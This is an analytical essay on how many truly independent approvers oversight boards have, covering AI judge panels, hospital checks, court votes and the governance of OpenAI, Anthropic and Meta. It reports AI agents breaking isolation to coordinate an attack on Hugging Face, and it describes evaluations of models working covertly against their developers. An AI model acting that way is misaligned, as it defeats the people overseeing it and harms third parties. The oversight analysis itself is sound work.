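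In the simplest case, *n* people each estimate what a contract will cost, and the firm averages their estimates. Every person's error has the same variance σ², which is the average squared error if nobody is biased. Any two people's errors have the same correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the sum of the errors contains σ² once for each person and ρσ² once for each ordered pair, of which there are *n*(*n* − 1). Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

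σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*.

If the errors were independent, the average of *m* estimates would have a variance of σ²/*m*. The two variances are equal when

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

so *m* is the effective number of independent people. At a correlation of 0.5, five people count as 5/3, or 1.67, and a hundred count as 1.98. As *n* grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no number of people can ever count as more than two. At a correlation of 0.1, five people already count as 3.57.

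The same formula works for yes-or-no decisions if we score each decision 1 when the approver is wrong and 0 when right. But it is hard to find enough decisions with a known right answer. Language models that grade other models' answers are convenient for this, because researchers can give them thousands of questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine such AI judges from seven companies' model families. The main task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

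Across 1,000 items, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Five would have been equivalent to 1.96, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the number above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli estimates that judges with the same individual weaknesses but independent errors would have reached about 94%. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, explained only 7% of the gap between 72.0% and 94%.

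Human annotators scored much better on this measure, between 4.0 and 5.8 on three sets of questions. But the comparison favors them, because a mistake that most of the humans share is counted as the right answer, so the method can't detect it. A firm would miss its board's shared mistakes in the same way if it counted an approver as wrong whenever the rest of the board disagreed.

### Boards that need everyone's consent

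The correlation formula is about averaging errors, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out, and a board that needs everyone's consent doesn't average anything. A harmful request gets past it only if every member wrongly approves. If each member wrongly approves a share *p* of harmful requests, *m* independent members would all approve a share *p* to the power *m*. Suppose the real board lets through a share *q*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

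*m* = log *q* / log *p*.

If one member lets through 10% of harmful requests, a board that lets through 1% is equivalent to two independent approvers, and a board that lets through 0.1% is equivalent to three.

Now suppose that all five members fail on 3% of harmful requests, perhaps because the documents are convincing forgeries, and that each member fails independently on 7% of the rest. Each member then fails on 9.8% of harmful requests, and all five fail together on 3.0%. The logarithm measure gives about 1.5 independent members. The correlation between any two members' failures is 0.285, so the correlation formula gives about 2.3.

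A firm that trusted the higher number would expect about 4 harmful requests in 1,000 to get through, but 30 would. The numbers differ because separate and shared failures have different effects under averaging and unanimity. In an average, separate failures add noise, which each extra member reduces, so the formula rises from 1.6 for two members to 2.3 for five, with a ceiling of 3.5. Under unanimity, two members already stop nearly all of the separate failures, and adding more can't reduce the 3% of harmful requests that every member misses. The logarithm measure is therefore 1.4 for two members and 1.5 for either five or fifty.

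The correlation formula also uses only pairs of members, which is not enough to determine how five people vote together. The result would differ if the failure rate and the correlation stayed the same, but harmful requests ranged smoothly from easy to hard instead of falling into two kinds. If their difficulty followed a beta distribution, a standard choice, all five members would fail together on about 0.7% of harmful requests, and the logarithm measure would be 2.2.

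The correlation formula can give a lower number than the logarithm measure. In Kohli's data, the judges were wrong 32% of the time on average, and all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. These figures give 2.6 effective judges on the logarithm measure, compared with 2.18 from the correlation formula. So an effective number means little unless the firm also states which measure it used and how many votes an approval needs.

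### Second signatures in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. For 3,563 of these doses, the hospital's policy required an independent check, in which neither nurse tells the other what to expect. The nurses did this for 36 of the 3,563 doses (1%). For another 92.5%, a second nurse checked, but the first had shared some details, such as the name of the drug.

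The double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100 and the others had 71. The comparison is rough because only 231 doses lacked a complete check. More than nine doses in ten nominally had two approvers, but the observers saw too few independent checks to tell whether those work. The policy took an estimated 133 hours of nurses' time a day. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of thirteen studies, found that only three reported whether and how they had separated independent checks from other checks, so much of the earlier research can't show whether independent checks work either.

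*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial from March 2026, tested checks designed to be independent. Researchers planted errors in simulated medication rounds, and 82 nurses from two children's hospitals checked the doses both alone and in pairs. Single nurses caught 66.3% of the errors and pairs caught 77.7%. Pairs would have caught about 89% if the two nurses had missed errors independently, each at the rate of a nurse working alone. On the logarithm measure, a pair was worth about 1.4 independent nurses.

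| Nurses | Errors missed by one nurse | Errors missed by two | Effective number of checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.7% | 22.3% | 1.4 |
| Five or more years' experience | 36.8% | 17.5% | 1.7 |
| Less than five years' experience | 27.0% | 33.0% | 0.8 |

The last row probably means no benefit rather than harm, since the difference between one inexperienced nurse and two was well within chance. A value below 1 is possible, but only if having a partner changes how people work, because a second approver who does nothing leaves the number at 1. The trial found signs of such a change. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first checker of a pair, presumably because they tried less hard in a pair, knowing that somebody else would look.

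Both hospital studies could compare what a nurse did with what the prescription required. But for many of a sign-off board's decisions, such as whether to raise a spending limit, nobody has a list of right answers, so the votes are the only evidence.

### The 4.68 justices

In 2003, the mathematician Lawrence Sirovich estimated the effective number of justices on the US Supreme Court from their votes alone. He used eight years of decisions by the same nine justices. Edelman's *The Dimension of the Supreme Court* explains and criticises the method.

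Sirovich recorded which justices were in the majority in each case and counted how often each line-up occurred. He then calculated the entropy of the line-ups, a measure of how unpredictable they are. If line-up *j* occurs with probability *p*ⱼ, the entropy in bits is

−Σ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ.

Nine justices who voted by flipping coins would produce 256 equally likely majorities, an entropy of 8 bits. A court that always split the same way would have an entropy of 0. Sirovich added one to the entropy to get the effective number of justices, so the coin-flippers count as nine and the predictable court as one. The real Court had an entropy of 3.68 bits, or 4.68 effective justices.

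Edelman, a professor of mathematics and law, liked the idea but disputed the number. Sirovich had left out 30% of the cases, including those in which a justice voted differently on different parts, and these were the cases where the justices varied most. He also counted justices as agreeing if they reached the same outcome for different reasons. In *Lawrence v. Texas*, five justices struck down all laws against sodomy, while Justice O'Connor would have struck down only those aimed at homosexual conduct, but Sirovich's method puts all six in one majority. When Edelman counted the groups of justices who signed a common opinion, he got 6.87. He thought this figure was probably too high and, if forced to choose, would have averaged it with Sirovich's.

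His more serious objection is that entropy measures variety, which people may not want from a court. Nine justices who agreed on everything would count as one, and so would a court on which the same five outvoted the same four in every case. Justices who voted by flipping coins would get the highest possible score, even though they would be useless as judges.

The same problem appears on a board of four insiders who always vote together and one outsider. If the outsider dissents half the time, the entropy is 1 bit and the board counts as two approvers. If the outsider always or never dissents, the board counts as one approver, even though under a unanimity rule an outsider who always dissents would block every proposal and one who never dissents would block none.

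In Voteview's *The Unidimensional Supreme Court* (2003), the political scientist Keith Poole interpreted the same votes differently. He found that a single line from liberal to conservative predicted 93% of the individual votes in cases that were not unanimous. Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, at one end, disagreed with each other in under 7% of all cases, while each disagreed with John Paul Stevens, at the other end, in about 44%. The Court decides by majority, but if it needed unanimity and Poole is right, the other seven would accept any change that Stevens and Thomas both accepted. Nine justices would then count as two for the interest check, while Sirovich's method gives 4.68.

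### What a record of votes leaves out

Sirovich found that 47% of the decisions he analysed were unanimous. According to The Washington Post's *Supreme Court Independence, by the Numbers*, he suggested that these were "no-brainers", and his estimate rose to 6.2 without them. But it is impossible to tell from the votes whether nine people agreed because the case was easy or because they thought alike. Poole notes that researchers normally discard unanimous votes when estimating preferences, because these votes provide no information without strong assumptions about where proposals come from.

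A firm's approval log probably has a much higher share of easy cases than the Supreme Court's docket, because the Court chooses its cases and most of what an agent asks to buy is unobjectionable. Including all the easy cases will make five independent approvers look as if they vote as one, but excluding every unanimous approval also removes the cases where all five made the same mistake.

A veto can also affect decisions without appearing in the log. When the chair of the five-person board proposes a limit just under $40,000 to secure the outsider's vote, the minutes record a unanimous approval. The outsider looks redundant by any measure based on votes, even though the veto has kept the limit about $25,000 lower than the chair wanted. To detect this, the firm would need to know what the chair would have proposed without the veto, or at least have drafts, withdrawn requests and messages asking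 what the outsider would accept.

When approvers say yes to nearly everything, the estimate depends on the few requests they refuse. Suppose each of five approvers refuses 5 requests in 1,000. If no two of them ever refuse the same request, the correlation formula gives about 5 independent approvers. If all five refuse one request in common, it gives 2.8, and if they refuse two in common, it gives 1.9. Two decisions out of 1,000 can therefore lower the estimate from about five independent approvers to about two.

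Records of mistakes will tend to contain too few shared ones, which makes the board look more independent than it is. A firm usually learns of a wrongly approved payment because someone complains or money goes missing. If one member of the board misses a problem and another catches it, there is a refusal to look at afterwards, but if all five miss it, nobody inside the firm may ever know.

### Planting mistakes on purpose

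The planted flaws that Pistillo and colleagues suggest can help fill this gap, because they also show how often all the approvers fail together. But a good board rarely fails as a whole, so measuring how often it does takes a great many tests.

Suppose one approver wrongly approves 10% of flawed requests, and the board has no joint failures in 100 tests. If the true rate of joint failure were *q*, the chance of seeing none in 100 tests would be (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls below 5% once *q* is above about 3%, so the firm can rule out only rates higher than that with 95% confidence. A joint failure rate of 3% corresponds to log 0.03/log 0.1, or about 1.5 effective approvers. The board might have five effective approvers, but 100 tests without a joint failure can establish only that it has at least about 1.5.

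| Effective approvers to demonstrate | Highest joint failure rate allowed | Tests needed with no joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.2% | 94 |
| 2 | 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 5 | 0.001% | about 300,000 |

At one test per working day, demonstrating three effective approvers would take about twelve years, and the board's members would have changed by then. Boards with better approvers need even more tests. If each approver fails only 5% of the time, 100 clean tests support about 1.2 effective approvers, because the board's failure rate is now compared with a lower individual rate.

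A shortcut is to count how often approvers fail on the same requests. If two approvers each fail 10 of 100 tests, they should both fail on the same request about once if they are independent. If they share six failures, the firm has evidence within a few months that they are not. Estimating the whole board's joint failure rate from pairs also requires an assumption about how shared failures arise. In the example above, the same correlation between pairs was compatible with joint failure rates of 0.7% and 3%. It is therefore much easier to show from overlap that a board isn't independent than to show that it is.

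Planted flaws are also limited to the kinds that somebody thought of planting. If the test designer has the same training as the approvers, the tests will omit the flaws that none of them would recognise. An AI model could generate many more flawed requests than a person could, but it would have its own blind spots. If the approvers also use that model to review requests, the tests may omit the same flaws that get past the approvers.

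### Five approvers and one briefing

An AI-written briefing gives approvers a common source of error even when their jobs, training and interests differ. Suppose a briefing misdescribes 5% of harmful requests, and each of five approvers independently catches 20% of the misdescribed requests and 95% of the others. Each approver then misses 8.75% of harmful requests, and all five miss the same request 1.6% of the time, so the board is worth 1.7 independent approvers. If one approver read the original documents instead of the briefing, and missed just as many requests but for unrelated reasons, all five would miss the same request 0.18% of the time and the board would be worth 2.6.

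These rates are invented, and the important one is how often people notice that a briefing is wrong. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial of covertly persuasive agents that suggests this rate could be low.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested whether AI errors had spread to people's public forecasts. He gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he cites as typical for people. At 0.77, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. He then checked whether human forecasts had moved towards the models' answers on 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. They had, but no more than one would expect if people and models were both moving towards the truth.

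That is weak reassurance. Spiro calculates that his test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. The human forecasters were also experienced and considerably more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. He measured the later forecasts from February 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for more than a couple of months. Their situation was very different from that of an approver with forty requests to review before lunch, each with a neat summary on top.

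Giving each approver a briefing from a different company's model would help a little. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured the errors of 21 AI judges that checked product descriptions for online shops. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. All 21 together were worth about 2.6 independent judges, although the panel did outperform each of its members, unlike Kohli's panel. *RoPoLL* (2026) found average correlations of 0.49 on two sets of questions and 0.71 on another, which imply that a panel of any size would be worth at most 2.0 and 1.4 independent judges, respectively. The right answers in the set with the highest correlation came from an AI model, GPT-4, so part of the agreement there may reflect how the researchers built the test.

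Better models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several hundred models and found that the more accurate ones tended to agree more on their wrong answers. Some of the overlap has an obvious cause, such as one model being built on another. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Many of the models in these studies are now old, so the exact correlations have probably changed. If the pattern holds, a firm that upgrades all its briefings to the best models will see fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors will appear in every briefing.

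A more general version of this worry is that the approvers can no longer follow the subject at all. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a hypothetical superintelligent AI system with governing powers. People can hold a central bank to account through separate checks such as legislators, courts and published reports. Rost argues that these checks stay independent only because people can roughly understand what the institution is doing, and that they would all weaken together if people couldn't. The argument is theoretical, but a milder form applies to any board whose members need an AI to explain what the agent is proposing.

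Tests with planted flaws can measure how much approvers depend on the briefing only if the briefing is wrong too. If a firm plants a bad payment and the briefing correctly describes it as suspicious, all five approvers will refuse it, and the firm will have tested the briefing. To test the approvers, the firm would have to pair the bad payment with a confident briefing that recommends it, then see who opens the invoice.

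## How independent are the people who approve decisions at AI companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given some power to people outside their management. A charity's committee can halt the release of an OpenAI model, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. Both companies are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The outsiders act as a check on the managers' interests only if they want something different from the managers and the managers can't replace them for it.

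### What OpenAI's safety committee can stop

A charity called the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, the company that runs OpenAI's business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. In May 2024, OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee that could only make recommendations to the board (OpenAI, 2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was one of the four directors who led the committee.

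In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI before letting it restructure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that considers the restructuring a loss for the public, has followed what became of them. The committee can now order the company to reduce a risk, even by halting a release. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

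Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally requested a release delay twice, that its questions had held up other releases, and that there had been no pushback. OpenAI had good reason to show the court that its oversight worked, and outsiders don't know which models he meant or what worried the committee. Even so, two formal delays are better evidence that the committee's veto works than an organisation chart showing that it has one.

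The veto's scope is less clear. It covers "safety and security", which OpenAI has not publicly defined, and when the campaigners wrote in September, the Foundation had not published the written consent that sets out the committee's authority. This uncertainty matters because the company's worst known incident did not involve a release. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity evaluation, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 27 June OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

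Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee. If nobody did, its power to halt releases was of little use, like Mitterrand's power to refuse to sign ordinances once parliament had switched to ordinary laws.

The committee may also lack the time and staff to find out what the company is doing. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaigners found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people for its grant-making. Under the 2025 agreements, the company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, so the committee depends on the company it oversees for that support.

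### Two boards with mostly the same people

OpenAI lists eight Foundation directors, including Altman. David Vélez and Robin Vince have also joined the boards of both the Foundation and the company, and Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. If nobody has left, the Foundation has eleven directors, and nine of them are also directors of the company. The exceptions are Kolter and Christiano, who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The 2025 agreements required a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano's appointment appears to meet that condition.

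Someone who sits on both boards brings the same preferences to both meetings. Suppose the company's board approves a plan by six votes to three, and the Foundation's whole board then has to approve it by majority. If nobody changes sides, those six votes are a majority of the Foundation's eleven, so Kolter and Christiano can't stop the plan. They can stop it only if the company's directors split five to four and both vote no.

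Different duties might still produce different votes, as they did for the German judges who shared their parties' principles on tax. Directors who sit on both boards must attend annual training on what they owe to each. But the judges and the politicians were different people, whereas a director on both boards might have to approve something for the company and then block it for the charity, which is a lot to ask.

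Some directors also have other ties to the company. Vélez and Vince each run a firm that is a big enough customer for OpenAI to profile it on its website. The Foundation's stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain. A director who cared only about the Foundation's grants would have a reason to want that value to rise, which is presumably why the rule about considering only the mission matters so much.

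The number of independent approvers here depends on a judgement about the nine people who sit on both boards. If all nine belong to the company's bloc and the other two form a second bloc, the effective number is 1.42. If only Altman and the two customers belong to the company's bloc, and the other eight people are independent of it and of each other, the number is 7.12. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how the directors would vote if safety and profit clearly conflicted, and outsiders have not seen such a vote.

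On a strict count there is one controller, because the Foundation appoints the company's directors and a committee of the Foundation's own board holds the veto. There are two if the committee would actually refuse something the company's managers want, as Kolter's testimony suggests it would.

### Anthropic's trust and an empty seat

Anthropic doesn't need the consent of its Long-Term Benefit Trust to release anything. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* introduced the trust in 2023 as five people with no financial interest in the company, who would select and remove a growing share of its directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they could at first elect one of the five directors. That number was to rise to three, and by 2026 it was four of seven.

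The trust also advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself and has to act through the directors it elects. Trustees serve one-year terms, and existing trustees choose new ones in what Anthropic describes as "consultation with Anthropic", so the company can comment on who oversees it but the trustees have the final say.

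The trust's appointees lost their majority on Anthropic's board within months of gaining it. When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees were now a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found his seat still empty on 7 October. The trust had elected three of the six remaining directors: Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell (loops identified Liddell as the trust's choice by elimination). Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. If the six directors tied, the chief executive decided.

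If each director votes as the people who elected them would want, and the Amodeis are one bloc, the board has three blocs. With the seat empty, any two blocs could win a vote together, but none could win alone, because the trust's three directors would lose a tie if the chief executive opposed them. The blocs therefore had equal voting power, and the effective number was 3.00. If the trust fills the seat, its four directors can outvote everyone else, and the number falls to 1.00.

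On this measure, the board looked most independent when the trust had lost its majority. The measure is accurate, but the trust's purpose is to choose the approvers, not to be an additional one. At full strength, it is a single controller whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

Anthropic then changed the rules for the remaining seats by becoming a public company. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director whom the trust doesn't elect. The founders can now also decide who fills the seat that used to belong to the preferred investors.

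According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, each founder has one vote on how to use the 50.1%, and a majority of them normally decides, so Dario Amodei can't use it alone. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the founders' special share starts to lapse, and the company takes it back after another 450 days.

| Anthropic's board, if directors follow whoever elects them | Seats | Effective blocs by seats | Effective blocs by voting power | Who can approve alone |
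|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the listing, one trust seat empty | Trust 3, Amodeis 2, preferred investors 1 | 2.57 | 3.00 | Nobody |
| Before the listing, all seats filled | Trust 4, Amodeis 2, preferred investors 1 | 2.33 | 1.00 | The trust |
| After the listing, all seats filled | Trust 4, founders 3 | 1.96 | 1.00 | The trust |
| After the listing, one trust seat empty | Trust 3, founders 3 | 2.00 | 1.00 | The founders |

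The last two rows assume that the board still has seven seats, and the last row also assumes that the chief executive still breaks ties. If both assumptions are right, one empty seat now moves control of the board from the trust to the founders. Before the listing, one empty seat left nobody in control.

The assumption that directors follow whoever elected them is the weakest part of this count. Hastings co-founded Netflix and Narasimhan runs a large company, so neither is likely to need the seat. If the Amodeis vote as one bloc and the other five directors on a full board each decide for themselves, the effective number by seats is 5.44. The trust can still remove its directors, but the trustees might well prefer directors who make up their own minds.

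Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees other than the founders get special shares that vote on certain limited matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If he is right, the trust keeps its power only as long as either the founders or enough employees accept it. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put growing pressure on the arrangement. The agreement that governs the trust was still not public in early October, and loops could only presume that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

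The board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report on the filing, lists its members as Narasimhan and Liddell, so the trust probably elected both. The same filing lists Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's managers, as a member of the committee that handles nominations. Companies listed on Nasdaq must normally fill that committee with independent directors. Anthropic is exempt because the trust, which is meant to limit the managers, has enough power over the board to make Anthropic a "controlled company".

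### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which also develops AI models, has an outside Oversight Board of 21 members that rules on posts. One of its founding members describes it in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. Meta must obey the Board's decisions on individual cases. For example, Meta took down a video that Taiwanese authorities had made to warn people about scams, then reversed its decision after the Board overturned it. The Board's broader recommendations are only advice, though one of its committees publishes an assessment of how Meta responds.

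Meta acts without needing the Board's approval first, and the Board may undo the decision later. That works for a video that Meta can put back, but it would work badly for an AI agent that has already broken into another company.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can stop | Model releases, and other decisions on safety and security that OpenAI has not defined | Nothing directly, but it elects and removes most directors | Meta's decisions on individual posts, after Meta has made them |
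| Who chooses its members | The Foundation's board, whose committee it is | The existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Meta chose many of the first members, and the Board now recruits its own |
| Money | OpenAI must supply what the Foundation reasonably needs | Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic | Meta is the only contributor to the fund that pays for it |
| Overlap with the company's directors | Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors | None among the trustees and directors named here | None among its members as such |
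| Veto or advice | Veto | Advice, with power over who votes | Binding on cases, advice on everything else |

The Board's founding member insists that Meta's money has not compromised its independence. That may be true, but published assessments are more useful than a member's own judgement because outsiders can check them. Just Security's writer criticises OpenAI's committee for keeping its decisions private. The committee can veto important decisions but has little public record, while the Board has authority over posts and a public record.

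### Evaluators who can publish but not refuse

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

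UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator. In the lowest, the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the only organisation in the top tier. Six of its researchers have Anthropic laptops, desks in Anthropic's offices and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors.

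Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can then tell the public what kind of material is missing and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, which can't remove its inspectors, Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and presumably could end the arrangement.

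OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators get access to some internal resources but less than an employee would have. He thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the White House accord, the commitment OpenAI cited. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

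Apollo's part shows what an evaluator can examine. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to work secretly against their developers.
- Tough testing does not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing well at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within the access the two have agreed on.

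Neither company has announced that an evaluator can stop a release or a training run, so the evaluators do not add to the number of controllers. They are advisers who can speak publicly. Their reports could still make the existing vetoes more useful. OpenAI's safety committee consists of part-time directors with no known staff, and reports from METR and Apollo would give them an account other than the company's own.

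### A small profession

Critics of this kind of oversight worry that the outsiders aren't independent, because the evaluators, the trustees and the companies' safety staff may have trained together, moved between the same employers and relied on the same donors. Several kinds of ties are documented, and some worry me less than other people would expect.

Financial ties are the easiest to trace. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, with which it has run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could plausibly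 pass that test, since it is large enough to do without Anthropic. It would fail the test that a group of evaluators proposed in an open letter, which is that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is also close to OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but the main readers of Goodfire's assessments will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

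Christiano's career shows how closely these institutions are connected. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on aligning AI systems with what people want, then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, but it did so while announcing his appointment. He will keep the government post but recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The government's evaluators will therefore lose some of his help now that he has joined OpenAI's committee.

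Former employees aren't necessarily loyal to their old company. Some former OpenAI researchers, for example, object to the evaluators' terms. Common training is probably a bigger problem for the error check than for the interest check. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if its methods miss a flaw at one company, they will probably miss it at the other. But seeing both companies also lets METR notice when one is doing worse.

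The claim about common donors is harder to assess. Someone would have to compare the funding of METR, SecureBio and the other nonprofits over several years, and show that a shared donor had affected what they published. Without that evidence, the claim is a reasonable suspicion but doesn't justify treating the evaluators as one bloc.

The usual reply to concerns about approvers' independence is that few people can do the job. Tom's Guide repeats an estimate from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 focus on its safety. The estimate is rough and depends on who counts as a safety researcher. If it is anywhere near right, the six companies that signed the accord would need over a third of those safety researchers, 72 people, for each company to take in two teams of six. A rule that excluded everyone who had ever worked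 for one of these companies, or with someone who had, might leave nobody eligible.

Anthropic's trust avoids the problem by recruiting from other fields. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health, and its other trustees include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, national security expert Richard Fontaine and physicist Christopher Stubbs. They are unlikely to share a professional outlook with one another, let alone with Anthropic's safety staff. Mowshowitz complains that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees may be well placed to notice if the company is putting revenue first, but they would need someone else to tell them if a model test was badly designed.

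Evaluators from inside the profession have published unwelcome findings. METR, working with Redwood Research, documented the Hugging Face attack in August 2026, including how roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than three months later, so METR evidently kept its access despite the report. METR is also investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems.

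The August report was a fairly easy test of independence, however, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet. A harder test would be a problem known only to the company and the evaluator. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't demand a cut just because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence. Apollo also can't publish what an employee reveals in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits the conclusions.

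## How independent are the people who approve government uses of AI?

Governments also ask officials to sign off on risky uses of AI, and some of these officials can refuse, unlike the evaluators inside AI companies. The US military's strictest rule requires three senior signatures, all from people who take direction from the same Secretary. Britain's rule on surveillance warrants, which Parliament didn't write with AI in mind, requires two, from a minister and a judge whom the minister can't dismiss.

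### Three signatures for an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) governs such weapons and requires senior officials to review some of them. According to the Congressional Research Service, three people must approve a system before formal development starts: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before troops can have the weapon, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering.

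The review leaves out many weapons. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, it doesn't apply to non-lethal systems or to those that protect bases and ships from attack, some of which have existed for decades, because the military has other procedures for checking them.

The Secretary of Defense directs all four signatories. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them. A Secretary who wants a weapon can press the three who must sign and, if one of them refuses, ask the president for a replacement. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Charles Q. Brown, with more than two years of his term left, and other senior officers almost certainly noticed. On a strict count, then, a single person can control the approval of an autonomous weapon.

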